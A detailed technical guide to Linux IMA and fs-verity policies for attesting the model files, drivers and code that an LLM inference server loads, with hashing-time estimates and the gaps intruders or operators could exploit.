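An intruder who can write to the cache can change the model's calculations without touching the weights or the Python files. A verifier that ignores unknown digests from the cache would miss the change. To prevent this, the operator can fill the cache on a trusted build machine with the same GPU type and software versions, approve the digests, and mount the cache read-only. If the server still compiles something new, the verifier should flag the unknown cache file for investigation.

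llama.cpp normally compiles its CUDA code at build time, so the digest of `libggml-cuda.so` covers it. But if the library contains only a portable form of the code for the GPU in use, NVIDIA's driver translates it at run time and keeps a cache of its own. Building the library for the exact GPU type avoids the translation.

### Drivers and firmware

Part of the GPU driver runs inside the Linux kernel and can read or change anything the server computes. The rule `measure func=MODULE_CHECK` records a driver module when the kernel loads it from a file. Many distributions compress module files. In Linux 6.19, IMA adds the record after the kernel has decompressed the module, but it hashes the compressed data, so the approved list needs the digest of the compressed file on disk, such as `nvidia.ko.zst`.

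Programs can also load a module with the older system call `init_module()`, which passes the module's contents from memory. Loading tools use this call when they decompress the module themselves. `MODULE_CHECK` doesn't apply because the kernel receives no file. Instead, the 6.19.6 kernel records a hash of the contents under the name `init_module`, but only if a `CRITICAL_DATA` rule, such as the one in Group A, is active.

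`measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK` covers firmware files that the kernel reads for a device, including those that NVIDIA's driver sends to the GPU's management processor. It doesn't cover firmware stored permanently on the card or firmware that a program supplies through sysfs, though the kernel can refuse the latter under an `appraise` rule.

Drivers often load early in the boot. If the operator's policy takes effect after the GPU driver loads, IMA does not record the driver. Booting with `ima_policy=tcb` prevents this because, according to the IMA documentation, that policy has both rules.

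### Arguments and environment variables

The Linux kernel documentation lists a hook for the command line of a new kernel, `KEXEC_CMDLINE`, but none for the arguments or environment of an ordinary program. A digest of the server program therefore doesn't show which arguments or environment variables the server was started with.

For example, vLLM's option `--quantization fp8` converts 16-bit weights to 8 bits while loading them. An operator who starts the 70-billion-parameter model with this option needs about half as much GPU memory for its weights. The server still opens all 30 approved shards, and the measurement list is the same as for the full-precision model. A customer who paid for full precision can't detect the difference from the list.

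Environment variables can also make the server load other code. `LD_PRELOAD` adds a shared library, and `PYTHONPATH` adds a directory of Python modules. IMA doesn't record the variables, but it records the files they bring in if the rules cover those files. Code passed with `python3 -c` has no file, so the list shows only the interpreter.

The operator can put the options in a wrapper script and execute it directly, which gives the script its own `BPRM_CHECK` record. The record shows that the wrapper ran, but not that it started the server now answering requests. Somebody could have stopped the wrapper's server and started another from the same files with different options.

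### Containers

The host's IMA policy also applies to processes in containers. Struczynski (2020) explained in *Introduce IMA namespace* that IMA can't tell whether a process belongs to a container. All containers on a machine share one policy and one measurement list.

The path in a record is normally the one visible inside the container. If the host's `/srv/models` appears there as `/models`, the record for shard 17 begins with `/models/m70b/`, and a search for `/srv/models/m70b/` won't find it. If a process on the host opened the shard first, the record has the host path, and the container's later open adds no new record. Two containers may have different `/usr/bin/python3` files. The list then has two records with the same path and different digests, and doesn't show which container ran which file.

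The `fsuuid` rule doesn't select files inside the container image, which are usually accessed through an overlay. Many inference images also run as root, which group F doesn't cover. A rule with `fsname=overlay` selects the image's Python files regardless of the user. The repeated hashing of overlays on XFS in Linux 6.13 to 7.0 affects these files too.

IMA namespaces would give each container its own policy and measurement list. A version of the patches that Berger posted in April 2022 would also have kept the host's rules in force, checking each file access against the container's policy and then every policy above it. Without the host's rules, root could create a namespace, run a program there and then delete the namespace along with the record of it. Berger's version 13, from July 2022, had grown to 26 patches. The Linux kernel log for IMA shows no namespace support in changes from February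 to 4 August 2026, so operators still have to work with a single list.

### Rules to add to the model policy

These rules complete the policy for model files:

```
# G: programs, libraries, drivers and firmware
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=FIRMWARE_CHECK
# H: Python code and other files in container images
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsname=overlay
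```

Group G matches the corresponding rules in `tcb`, which the kernel drops when it loads a custom policy. G is enough for a compiled server outside a container. A Python server outside a container needs G and F, and one inside a container needs G and H. Group H also records logs and temporary files that any container writes to its overlay and reads back. Running containers with a read-only root filesystem prevents most of these records.

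The new rules can go anywhere in the policy, because the exclusions in groups B and E apply only to `FILE_CHECK` and don't match overlays. IMA therefore also measures programs that run from `/dev/shm` or from an unnamed file made with `memfd_create()`. The `tcb` policy exempts these programs because it excludes tmpfs.

After starting a server outside a container, the operator can list the files from which it has mapped executable code:

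```
awk '$2 ~ /x/ && $6 ~ /^\// {print $6}' /proc/<pid>/maps | sort -u
```

Each file should have a record in the measurement list, possibly under another path if a program opened it through a different mount first. If a record is missing, the server may have started before the policy took effect, or it may have used `mprotect()` to make the mapping executable.

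## How long does hashing a large model take?

Hashing the 140 GB model takes about 70 seconds on a recent processor if the server opens its shards one after another, because one core computes SHA-256 at roughly 2 GB per second. Opening eight shards at once can cut this to about 9 seconds if the storage can deliver data fast enough. This delay occurs when the server first starts after a boot, and again whenever the kernel has discarded the measured flags.

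### The hashing loop

In the Linux 6.18.5 code by Zohar and Hall, the function `ima_calc_file_hash_tfm()` does the work:

```
size = length of the file
allocate a buffer of one page
while offset < size:
    read up to one page into the buffer
    feed those bytes to the hash
    offset += number of bytes read
finish the hash
```

The thread that opens the file runs this loop, so `openat()` doesn't return until the loop ends. The hash is synchronous, so each call returns only after the processor has hashed the page. Extra cores don't speed up hashing a single shard, because SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and needs the result of each block before it can start the next.

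The disk doesn't sit idle while the processor computes. Biggers (2026), in *Remove buggy support for asynchronous hashes*, points out that on normal filesystems, a program that reads a file in order causes the kernel to fetch the next part in the background. Reading and hashing therefore overlap, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

```
time = size / min(storage rate, hash rate per core)
```

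With a drive that delivers 7 GB/s and a core that hashes 2 GB/s, the 140 GB model takes 140 / 2 = 70 seconds to hash. With a network disk that delivers 0.5 GB/s, it takes 280 seconds, and a faster processor makes no difference.

If several threads open different shards at the same time, each runs its own loop on its own core. For `n` threads, the formula becomes

```
time = size / min(storage rate, n × hash rate per core)
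```

Eight threads can hash 30 shards in four rounds of about 2.3 seconds each, or a little over 9 seconds, if the drive can deliver 16 GB/s. With the 7 GB/s drive, the time falls only to 20 seconds, and four threads are as fast as eight.

Eight worker processes that open all 30 shards in the same order hash them no faster than one process would. The first worker to reach shard 1 locks that inode while it hashes the file, and the other seven wait. All eight then move on to shard 2, where the same thing happens. Only one core is hashing at a time, so startup still takes about 70 seconds. To gain from parallel hashing, the workers would have to start at different shards, or another program would have to open the shards first.

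### Hash rates for current processors

The rate of 2 GB/s depends on processor instructions that carry out steps of SHA-256 directly. AMD's server processors have had them since 2017 and Intel's main Xeon line since 2021. This command prints `sha_ni` on an x86 machine that has them, or `sha2` on an Arm machine:

```
grep -m1 -ow -e sha_ni -e sha2 /proc/cpuinfo
```

In tests by Eric Biggers, who maintains fs-verity and parts of the kernel's cryptography code, one core of a Qualcomm chip hashed 1,864 MB/s with the Arm instructions and 358 MB/s with generic C code. *Stop legacy tfms from using the set_virt fallback path* (Biesheuvel, 2025) quotes these results from a mailing-list thread that Biggers cites in a 2026 commit message for typical rates. In July 2026, Biggers repeated the test on a development board for a phone processor, which hashed 50,000 messages of 4,096 bytes in 0.10 seconds,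 or about 2 GB/s (*Mark QCE as BROKEN*, Biggers, 2026).

The eBASH hash benchmark page *amd64 alder2,big* lists 2.05 cycles per byte on Intel's Golden Cove core, a design that Intel also used in its Sapphire Rapids servers. That is 1.46 GB/s at 3 GHz and 1.95 GB/s at 4 GHz.

SHA-512 is usually faster than SHA-256 on a 64-bit processor without hash instructions because it needs fewer rounds per byte. It runs 80 rounds for each 128-byte block, while SHA-256 runs 64 rounds for each 64-byte block. In one run on an AMD system, the Nettle cryptography library reached about 600 MB/s with SHA-512.

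The table applies these rates to a single thread. The last column is for a 1 TB model, which is about the size of one with a trillion parameters at one byte each, such as Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.

| Hash and processor | Rate | One shard (4.7 GB) | 140 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, Arm instructions | 1,864 MB/s | 2.5 s | 75 s | 9 min |
| SHA-256, Golden Cove at 3 GHz | 1,460 MB/s | 3.2 s | 96 s | 11 min |
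| SHA-512, AMD, no SHA-512 instructions | 600 MB/s | 7.8 s | 3.9 min | 28 min |
| SHA-256, Arm, generic C code | 358 MB/s | 13 s | 6.5 min | 47 min |

An older x86 server should be faster than the last row indicates, because the kernel also has versions of SHA-256 that use vector instructions such as AVX2. The first two rows are slightly optimistic because the benchmarks time only the hash, while IMA also makes about 1.15 million separate reads per shard and copies each page out of the cache.

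Eight threads at 2 GB/s each would hash the 1 TB model in 63 seconds if the storage delivered 16 GB/s. With the 7 GB/s drive, hashing takes 143 seconds for four or more threads.

A recent speed-up in the kernel's SHA-256 code doesn't help IMA. *Add support for 2-way interleaved hashing* (Biggers, 2025) lets one x86 core compute two hashes at once, working on one message while it waits for a step of the other. This raised throughput by 4% on an Intel Ice Lake server, 38% on Sapphire Rapids and 98% on an AMD Zen 4 processor. It requires two messages of equal length, but IMA hashes a whole file as a single message. fs-verity benefits because it hashes a file's blocks separately.

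### Reading the model twice

If the model is larger than free memory, the server may have to read parts of it from disk again after IMA has hashed them. The total is then

```
time = hashing time + (bytes read again / storage rate)
```

The machine with 64 GB of memory has to read the model from disk twice if the loader opens all 30 shards before it uses any of them. With the 7 GB/s drive and one hashing thread, startup takes 90 seconds, 70 for the hashing pass and 20 for the second read. With a 1 GB/s disk, each pass takes 140 seconds, so startup takes 280 seconds.

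A small shortage of memory can cause a lot of rereading. Suppose the machine has room for 128 GB of the 140 GB model. If the kernel always evicted the oldest pages, reading the last shards would evict the first ones. Rereading the first shards would then evict the next ones just before the loader reached them, and so on through the whole model. Linux doesn't evict pages strictly by age, so the amount reread is probably lower, but it can still be much more than the missing 12 GB.

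The problem is common on GPU servers, which may have more GPU memory than main memory. Loading the shards one at a time avoids it.

### The TPM's share

After hashing a file, the kernel extends the PCR once, and the TPM's work is the same for a 5 KB configuration file as for a 4.7 GB shard. TPM speeds vary, but if an extend takes 10 milliseconds, the 40 model files add 0.4 seconds, which is negligible compared with the hashing time.

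The server's own code takes very little time to hash, but extending the register for each file can be slow. A Python server may open 5,000 small files under groups F or H of the policy, and at 10 milliseconds each, the extends add up to 50 seconds. Opening files in parallel doesn't shorten this, because the kernel holds a single lock while it adds a record and extends the register. If the first start is slow, the number of new records is therefore worth checking as well as the size of the model.

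### Measured times, lockups and timeouts

Few measurements of IMA on large files exist, and no published study appears to time the loading of a language model under a `measure` rule. The times above are calculated from hash rates.

The closest thing to a field measurement is a bug report by Cui (2026), who saw IMA's file-hashing loop run for tens of seconds on large files under Linux 6.6, on both Arm and x86 machines. The kernel logged a "soft lockup", a warning that a thread has kept a core to itself for too long, in this case 50 seconds. The call trace runs from `openat()` through `ima_file_check()` to the SHA-256 code. Cui gives no file size, but at 2 GB/s, 50 seconds corresponds to 100 GB. Cui's patch, which Zohar (2026) discussed in *Add cond_resched() in ima_calc_file_hash_tfm loop*, would have made the loop offer its core to other threads after every 4 MB.

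Biggers replied that current kernels can interrupt such a loop on their own on most processor architectures. Cui then tested a development version of Linux 7.2, couldn't reproduce the warning, and agreed that 7.2 didn't need the patch. On a 6.6 kernel of the kind Cui used, which interrupts kernel code only at chosen points, a 140 GB model in a single GGUF file could still trigger the warning. The same model split into 30 shards is unlikely to trigger it, because opening each shard takes only a few seconds.

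Long hashes can also keep a server from starting. Many operators run a supervisor that kills and restarts a server if it isn't ready within, say, 60 seconds. If the kill interrupts one of IMA's reads, the measurement fails, and the kernel hashes that file from the beginning the next time it is opened. A server that needs 70 seconds to hash a single 140 GB file might therefore never finish. If the model is split into 30 shards, the kernel keeps the measurements of the finished shards after each restart.

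Shigeru Yoshida's 2026 patch, *Abort file hash computation on fatal signal*, describes a killed process that couldn't exit until IMA had finished hashing a very large file. The patch would make the hashing loop check for a kill signal, but the kernel's IMA commits up to 4 August 2026 don't include it. The operator should set the supervisor's time limit well above the calculated hashing time.

### The asynchronous option and its removal

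Before Linux 7.1, IMA had a second hashing loop for large files. If the operator set the boot option `ima.ahash_minsize`, the kernel used this loop for every file of at least that size. It could pass the data to a crypto engine, a separate piece of hardware that computes hashes, and work with two buffers:

1. The kernel read the first chunk of the file into buffer A and sent it to the engine.
2. While the engine hashed buffer A, the kernel read the next chunk into buffer B.
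3. When the engine finished, the kernel sent it buffer B and refilled buffer A.

Dmitry Kasatkin's commit *Provide double buffering for hash calculation* introduced the two buffers. His commit *Introduce multi-page collect buffers* made their size adjustable, because a crypto engine takes considerable time to set up each operation and works more efficiently on large chunks.

Biggers proposed removing all this code in March 2026, arguing that going to a separate engine and back is slow compared with using the hash instructions in modern processors. Zohar answered that the benefit had come from filling one buffer from a slow disk while the engine worked on the other. Biggers replied that the kernel's background reads already provide that overlap in the ordinary loop. Kasatkin (2026), who had written the code long before for Texas Instruments' OMAP mobile chips, agreed to the removal in the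 same thread.

The benchmarks support Biggers. In the 2025 test, the Qualcomm engine hashed 55 MB/s, and the processor's own instructions were about 34 times as fast. At the engine's speed, the 140 GB model would take 42 minutes to hash. In the 2026 test, the engine needed 10.76 seconds for work that the processor did in 0.10 seconds, and the processor still spent 5.14 seconds managing the engine.

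These tests used messages of 4,096 bytes, and an engine should do better with larger chunks. Biesheuvel thought it highly unlikely that this engine would match the processor at any message size, and noted that it has only one queue while the processor can hash on every core. Torvalds (2025) wrote in the same thread that he had never seen an external crypto accelerator worth using unless it was part of the device that handles the data. He added that setting up an asynchronous operation can take more work than the operation itself. Nobody in these threads tested a server's engine with SHA-256, so the case against the option on servers rests on these general arguments and the figures for phone hardware.

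The asynchronous code also had bugs. Biggers listed several in his commit message, and two of them could affect a model server:

- If several threads were the first to use the code at the same moment, one could use memory that another had already freed. Parallel workers at the first start create this situation.
- If the kernel could allocate only one buffer and then failed to read the file, the thread waited forever.

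Linux 7.1 removed the asynchronous loop, so `ima.ahash_minsize` has no effect there. On older kernels, an operator should leave it unset, which is the default.

### Shortening the wait

A warm-up step is the easiest way to get parallel hashing without changing the server. Because the kernel hashes a whole file at the open, a program only needs to open each shard and read one byte. This command does so for eight shards at a time:

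```
printf '%s\0' /srv/models/m70b/*.safetensors |
  xargs -0 -n 1 -P 8 head -c 1 > /dev/null
```

Group C of the policy covers the warm-up's opens because it applies to every reader of the volume. When the server starts, the measured flags are already set, so it opens each shard without waiting. The warm-up is best run right after a download, while much of the model is still in the page cache. If the old server can keep answering requests in the meantime, users don't notice the hashing.

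On a machine with too little memory for the model, the warm-up forces the second read, so whether it saves time depends on the disk's speed. With the 7 GB/s drive, eight warm-up threads take 20 seconds and the server's own reads take another 20, while a server that hashes and loads one shard at a time takes 70. With a 2 GB/s disk, the warm-up and the load take 70 seconds each, so the operator loses time unless the warm-up runs before anyone is waiting for the server. On filesystems where the kernel discards the flag at every open, such as ordinary FUSE mounts, the warm-up only adds work.

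Changing the algorithm with `ima_hash=` helps in fewer cases. On a processor without SHA-256 instructions, `ima_hash=sha512` may cut the time by a third or more. The verifier then needs a SHA-512 digest for every approved file, and because publishers and download sites commonly provide SHA-256, somebody has to compute the SHA-512 digests from a trusted copy. On a processor with SHA-256 instructions, SHA-256 is normally the better choice for both speed and availability of digests. SHA-1 can be faster still, but it is unsuitable for identifying weights because researchers have built pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 digest.

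Splitting a large single-file model into shards allows parallel hashing, and llama.cpp includes a tool that does this for GGUF files. The shards have new digests, so the operator should split the model before anyone draws up the approved list.

After the first start, the kernel loses the flags if it evicts an inode. A small background process can prevent eviction by holding all the model's files open. It needs almost no memory, because it keeps only the inodes and not the files' contents. While it runs, opening a shard for writing causes a violation even if the server is stopped, so updates should arrive as new files under a temporary name. Lowering the kernel setting `vm.vfs_cache_pressure` also makes eviction less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

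None of this carries over to another machine or survives a reboot. An operator who starts new cloud machines for each peak in demand has to wait the full hashing time on every one.

To find the real cost on a particular server, the operator can time the same open twice after a boot, before anything else has read the shard:

```
time head -c 1 /srv/models/m70b/model-00017-of-00030.safetensors > /dev/null
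```

The first run includes the disk reads, the hash and the TPM extend, and should take two to three seconds on a recent machine with a fast drive. The second should take a few milliseconds. If it takes as long as the first, the kernel isn't keeping the measured flag for that file.

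## Can fs-verity replace hashing the whole file?

fs-verity can replace the full hash for a model on a local ext4, f2fs or btrfs volume. Opening a shard then takes milliseconds instead of seconds, and the kernel checks each block whenever it reads it from disk, including long after the open. In return, the approved list needs a different digest for every file. The operator also needs an `appraise` rule besides the `measure` rule, because IMA adds no record for a file that lacks fs-verity.

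### The hash tree

fs-verity protects individual files, whereas dm-verity protects a whole disk device, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page. A program enables fs-verity on one file at a time through an ioctl, a system call for special operations on a file or device. The kernel then reads the file once, builds a tree of hashes over its blocks and stores the tree on the same filesystem.

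From then on, the kernel refuses to open the file for writing or to truncate it, even for root. Root can still rename, delete or replace the file, but has to make a copy to change its contents. Since no program can write to a shard while the server reads it, the shard can't cause violations, and the truncation flaw that Linux 7.2 fixed doesn't affect it.

Suppose the operator chooses SHA-256 and 4 KiB (4,096-byte) blocks for shard 17. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so one block holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes.

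| Level | Number of blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,147,461 | The 4.7 GB shard |
| Tree, level 1 | 8,965 | One hash for each data block |
| Tree, level 2 | 71 | One hash for each block of level 1 |
| Tree, level 3 | 1 | One hash for each block of level 2 |

Hashing the single block at level 3 gives the root hash. The tree has 9,037 blocks, or 37 MB, which adds 0.8% to the size of the shard. The trees for the whole 140 GB model take up about 1.1 GB.

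Suppose the server now reads data block 600,000, counting from zero. The kernel hashes the block and compares the result with hash number 64 in block 4,687 of level 1. To verify that level 1 block, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with hash number 79 in block 36 of level 2. It then checks the level 2 block against hash number 36 at level 3, and the level 3 block against the root hash. These four hashes take about 8 microseconds at 2 GB/s. The kernel keeps track of which tree blocks it has already checked while they stay in memory, so reading block 600,001 takes only one more hash.

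### From the root hash to the digest

The root hash is not yet the fs-verity digest. The kernel puts it into a 256-byte structure called the descriptor, along with the file's size and the parameters of the tree, and hashes that. In outline, with `pad` filling the last block of each level with zeros:

```
level = [SHA256(pad(block)) for each 4,096-byte block of the file]
while level has more than one hash:
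    level = [SHA256(pad(group)) for each group of 128 hashes in level]
root = level[0]
digest = SHA256(descriptor)
```

| Field of the descriptor | Bytes | Value for shard 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 1 |
| Hash algorithm | 1 | 1, for SHA-256 |
| Block size, as a power of two | 1 | 12, for 4,096 |
| Salt size | 1 | 0 |
| Reserved | 4 | Zeros |
| File size | 8 | 4,700,000,000 |
| Root hash | 64 | 32 bytes of hash, then zeros |
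| Salt | 32 | Zeros |
| Reserved | 144 | Zeros |

The salt is an optional value that the kernel hashes before each block. Anyone reproducing the digest needs the same salt, so a model publisher has good reason not to use one.

The descriptor includes the file size because the root hash alone is ambiguous. If somebody saved the level 3 block of shard 17 as a 4,096-byte file, that file would have the same root hash as the shard. Because of padding, a file that ends in the middle of a block also has the same root hash as a copy with a few zeros added at the end. In both cases the sizes differ, so the digests differ too.

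`sha256sum` reads the same shard as one long message and produces an unrelated digest. For a 4,096-byte file, the fs-verity root hash equals the `sha256sum` output, but the two digests still differ because fs-verity then hashes the descriptor. Converting one digest into the other requires the file itself, so a list of ordinary SHA-256 digests from a download site cannot be used to check fs-verity records.

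### The rule and the record

The Linux kernel documentation gives this rule for fs-verity digests:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
```

With `digest_type=verity`, IMA takes the digest from fs-verity instead of reading the file. The filesystem has just loaded the descriptor as part of the open, so the digest is already in memory when the `FILE_CHECK` hook runs. The template `ima-ngv2` has the fields `d-ngv2` and `n-ng`, the digest and the path. The `d-ngv2` field puts a type in front of the algorithm, as in this record:

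```
10 <template digest> ima-ngv2 verity:sha256:<fs-verity digest> /srv/models/m70b/model-00017-of-00030.safetensors
```

An ordinary file hash in the same template begins with `ima:sha256:`. The longer prefix and template name increase the record's size in the binary list from 136 to 145 bytes.

Without the type, a verifier could not tell how the kernel had computed the 64 hexadecimal digits after `sha256:`. If it compared them with the wrong list, an honest server would fail the check. An intruder could also exploit the ambiguity, because shard 17's fs-verity digest is the ordinary SHA-256 hash of its 256-byte descriptor. If the intruder briefly put a file containing only that descriptor at the shard's path under a rule for ordinary hashes, an untyped record would look as if IMA had measured the genuine 4.7 GB shard.

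The kernel accepts a verity rule without `template=ima-ngv2`, but it logs the notice "verity rules should include d-ngv2" and uses the default template, which doesn't record the digest type. The operator should treat that notice as an error.

The prefix can also be wrong. In the source from Zohar's 2022 patch, the kernel writes `verity` whenever a verity rule has matched the file, but it reuses any digest it has already collected for that inode. For example, if an `audit` rule without `digest_type` covers root's reads and root opens shard 17 before the server does, IMA hashes the whole file for the audit log. When the server then opens the shard under the verity rule, judging from the code, IMA records that ordinary hash in the measurement list with the prefix `verity:sha256:`, and the verifier rejects a genuine shard. Using `digest_type=verity` in every IMA rule that covers the model volume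 avoids this.

### How the 2022 patches settled the format

Zohar and Biggers worked out this design in the first half of 2022. The second version of Zohar's patches, from January, had a rule option `digest_type=hash|verity`, which used a file's fs-verity digest if it had one and otherwise hashed the file. A separate template field at the end of the record held the digest type.

Later versions dropped the fallback and made `verity` a requirement. In the change log of the 5 May 2022 cover letter, Zohar credits Biggers with the idea of putting the type in front of the digest instead of in its own field. Biggers also objected to signing a bare digest, because a signature for one kind of digest might then be accepted as a signature for another kind. In version 3 of IMA's signature format, `sigv3`, the signature therefore covers a hash of a small structure containing the type, the algorithm and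 the digest.

In the thread on the seventh version, Biggers noticed that the code ignored the verity option when the kernel had already read the whole file into memory, as it does for some files it loads itself. Zohar agreed that the policy should always decide and reordered the checks in the next version. The feature entered Linux 5.19 through the *integrity-v5.19* merge, which also updated the documentation to recommend the tree to people who want its "performance and security benefits".

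### Where the time goes

Enabling fs-verity takes about as long as hashing the file once, because the kernel has to read and hash every block. The operator does this after the download, before anyone is waiting for the server, and doesn't have to repeat it after a reboot. Opening a file then requires only reading the descriptor and extending the TPM, which together take under half a second for all 40 files.

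With fs-verity, the kernel still hashes each block every time it reads it from disk. At 2 GB/s per core, hashing all 140 GB takes about 70 seconds of processor time, the same as the full hash under an ordinary `measure` rule. But the kernel can do this work while the server loads, and ext4 hands it to background threads, which may run on several cores even for a single shard.

These figures are calculated from hash rates, not timed on a server:

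| Event | Ordinary `measure` rule | `digest_type=verity` |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model after the download | No work | About 70 s, once, with one thread |
| Opening the shards after a boot | About 70 s with one thread | Under half a second |
| Reading all the weights from disk | No further hashing | 70 s of processor time, during the reads |
| Reading only half the tensors | Hash of all 140 GB | 35 s of processor time |
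| Restarting while the data is still in memory | No hashing if the flags are still set | No hashing |
| Restarting after the kernel evicted the inodes but kept the disk's data | Hash of all 140 GB | Only the blocks it reads again |

fs-verity helps most on machines with little memory or slow disks, because it removes the separate pass over the file. In the earlier example of a machine with 64 GB of memory and a 1 GB/s disk, the server reads the model once instead of twice. This takes about 140 seconds instead of 280, since even one core can check blocks faster than the disk delivers them.

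A fast machine gains less from fs-verity on the first load. With a 7 GB/s drive, reading takes 20 seconds if four cores share the checks, but 70 seconds if one core does them all. The interleaved SHA-256 code that Biggers wrote in 2025 can speed up the checks.

The gain from fs-verity is largest for a file like llama.cpp's 26.8 GiB table, from which the model reads only 16 short pieces per token. If the pieces are in 16 different blocks, hashing those blocks takes about 33 microseconds per token once the tree blocks are in memory. No hashing is needed when the data blocks are in memory too.

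To measure the cost of the checks on a particular server, an operator can keep two copies of a shard, enable fs-verity on one and time a complete read of each. No IMA rule should cover the copies, or the open of the ordinary one will include its full hash:

```
sync; echo 3 > /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches
time cat <copy> > /dev/null
```

The first line empties the page cache and has to run before each read.

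fs-verity makes little difference to a Python server's own code, because it doesn't reduce the number of TPM extends.

### Checks after the open

For as long as the server uses the file, fs-verity checks any page that the kernel drops from memory and later reads from disk again. An ordinary hash doesn't cover these later reads.

Suppose an intruder with root access writes directly to the disk device and changes one weight in block 600,000 of shard 17. When the kernel next reads the block from disk, its hash doesn't match the one in the tree. A loader that uses `read()` gets an input/output error. A server that has mapped the file receives a `SIGBUS` signal, which normally kills it. Either way, the altered weight doesn't reach the model. A failing drive can cause the same errors, so an operator who sees them should check the hardware as well as looking for an intruder.

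The intruder could also rewrite the tree and the descriptor to match the altered block. This fails while the server has the file open, because the kernel keeps the original root hash in memory. Once the inode has left memory, the kernel loads the new descriptor, and the altered file passes verification. fs-verity alone doesn't detect the wrong model, since it checks a file only against its own tree. But IMA loses the measured flag along with the inode, so the next open adds a record with the new digest, and the verifier finds no match for it.

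fs-verity protects data on its way from the disk to the page cache. It doesn't check pages that are already in memory, or weights that the server has copied to a GPU.

### A file without fs-verity leaves no record

If a file matches the verity rule but doesn't have fs-verity enabled, the function that fetches the digest fails. In Zohar's mainline source of January 2026, IMA then returns the error `ENODATA` and discards the digest. In Debian's 6.19.6 source, `process_measurement()` skips the measurement record when it gets this error, and the open still succeeds under a `measure` rule.

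At first, in Linux 5.19, IMA instead added a record with a digest of zeros, and a comment in the source still describes this. In January 2023, Matt Bobrowski restored the older error handling so that IMA would not keep a digest of zeros for a file it had failed to measure. The kernel log lists his patch among the changes for 6.3, and it also went into the stable release 6.2.3. The repair made sense inside the kernel, but it removed the only sign of such a file that a remote verifier could see.

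An intruder with root access can use this to replace a shard:

1. The server starts, and IMA records 40 approved fs-verity digests.
2. The intruder writes an altered shard 17 under a temporary name, doesn't enable fs-verity on it, and renames it over the original.
3. The server restarts and opens the altered shard. IMA finds no fs-verity digest and adds no record.

The list still contains the 40 approved digests from the first start. Under an ordinary `measure` rule, step 3 would have added a record with an unexpected digest, because the new file has a new inode. Checking that all 40 digests are present detects a server that hasn't opened the genuine shard since boot, but not this replacement.

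The audit log does gain a message with the cause `no-verity-digest` at each such open. This command finds them:

```
ausearch -m INTEGRITY_DATA | grep no-verity-digest
```

The message contains the file's name but always gives the error number as zero, which Lawler proposed correcting in July 2026. An operator can use these messages to find files that somebody forgot to prepare, but a remote verifier can't rely on the audit log.

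An `appraise` rule turns the missing record into a failed open. With fs-verity on every file of the model volume, group C of the policy becomes:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7f8e-3b1a-4c52-9e64-a7f2b8d41c09 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
appraise func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7f8e-3b1a-4c52-9e64-a7f2b8d41c09 digest_type=verity appraise_type=sigv3
```

The second rule works only in enforce mode and requires a `sigv3` signature in the `security.ima` metadata of every file it covers. In the rule, `digest_type=verity` must come before `appraise_type=sigv3`. The verifier must also confirm that this rule was in force.

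The `appraise` rule interferes with preparing new files. A program has to open a file for reading before it can enable fs-verity, but the kernel refuses the open because the file has no fs-verity digest yet. The operator can either prepare the whole volume on another machine and attach it afterwards, or add `uid=990` to the `appraise` rule so that it applies only to the server's account. The second option lets the operator prepare files as root, but root could also open an altered shard and pass it to the server without leaving a record.

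An operator can also enable fs-verity and keep the ordinary `measure` rule. IMA then hashes every shard in full at the first open, and fs-verity checks later reads. The existing list of SHA-256 digests remains valid, though the records don't show whether fs-verity was on.

| Setup | Opening the shards after a boot | If an intruder substitutes a shard without fs-verity | If somebody alters the disk below the filesystem after the open |
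|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule, no fs-verity | About 70 s | Unexpected digest in the list | The server may use the altered data |
| Ordinary rule, fs-verity enabled | About 70 s | Unexpected digest in the list | The read fails |
| `measure` with `digest_type=verity` | Under half a second | No record | The read fails |
| `measure` and `appraise` with `digest_type=verity` | Under a second | The open fails | The read fails |

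`measure` with `digest_type=verity` should not be used alone when the evidence has to hold against an intruder with root access. If signing the files is impractical, the slower ordinary hash gives a remote verifier stronger evidence.

### Filesystems, copies and hash algorithms

A copy of the Linux kernel documentation from February 2026 lists ext4, f2fs and btrfs as the filesystems that support fs-verity. The model volume has so far used XFS, which isn't on the list. Developers have been posting patches for XFS since 2022, so a newer kernel may support it, but on the kernels described here the operator has to move the models to a volume with one of the listed filesystems. The rules must then contain the new volume's UUID. On ext4, the operator also has to turn on the verity feature for the volume, for example with `tune2fs -O verity`.

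tmpfs, FUSE and NFS don't have fs-verity either, so a copy of the model in `/dev/shm` needs the ordinary rule in group D. Overlays are less obvious. Zohar's source requests the digest for the inode that the server opened, and in a container that is the overlay's inode, which has no fs-verity information of its own. By that logic, a verity rule for `fsname=overlay` produces no record even if the file in the lower layer has fs-verity. A bind mount avoids this problem too.

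`cp`, `rsync` and ordinary archives preserve a file's contents but not its Merkle tree, so the operator has to enable fs-verity again on every machine. The digest is the same if the parameters are the same.

fs-verity supports SHA-256 and SHA-512. With SHA-512, only 64 hashes fit into a 4 KiB block, so the tree for shard 17 has four levels and takes up 1.6% of the shard's size. The boot option `ima_hash=` has no effect on these records, because IMA uses the algorithm of the tree.

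Before Linux 6.3, the fs-verity block size had to equal the memory page size, which is 64 KiB on some Arm servers. A server with 64 KiB pages and an older kernel can't reproduce a digest that the publisher computed with 4 KiB blocks.

### The documentation's "ima-sigv3" example

To record a signature next to the fs-verity digest, the operator needs a third template field. The Linux kernel documentation gives this example for programs, here on one line:

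```
measure func=BPRM_CHECK digest_type=verity template=ima-sigv3
```

The correct rule uses the template `ima-sigv2`, which the Linux kernel documentation lists as `d-ngv2`, `n-ng` and `sig`. No template called `ima-sigv3` exists. The mistake was already in the merge for Linux 5.19, which defines `ima-sigv2` in one file and recommends `ima-sigv3` in another. It probably dates from the review of the seventh version of the patches. Biggers pointed out that an example for version 3 signatures used a template named `ima-sigv2`, and Zohar replied that `ima-sigv3` would make more sense. The example was then changed without renaming the template.

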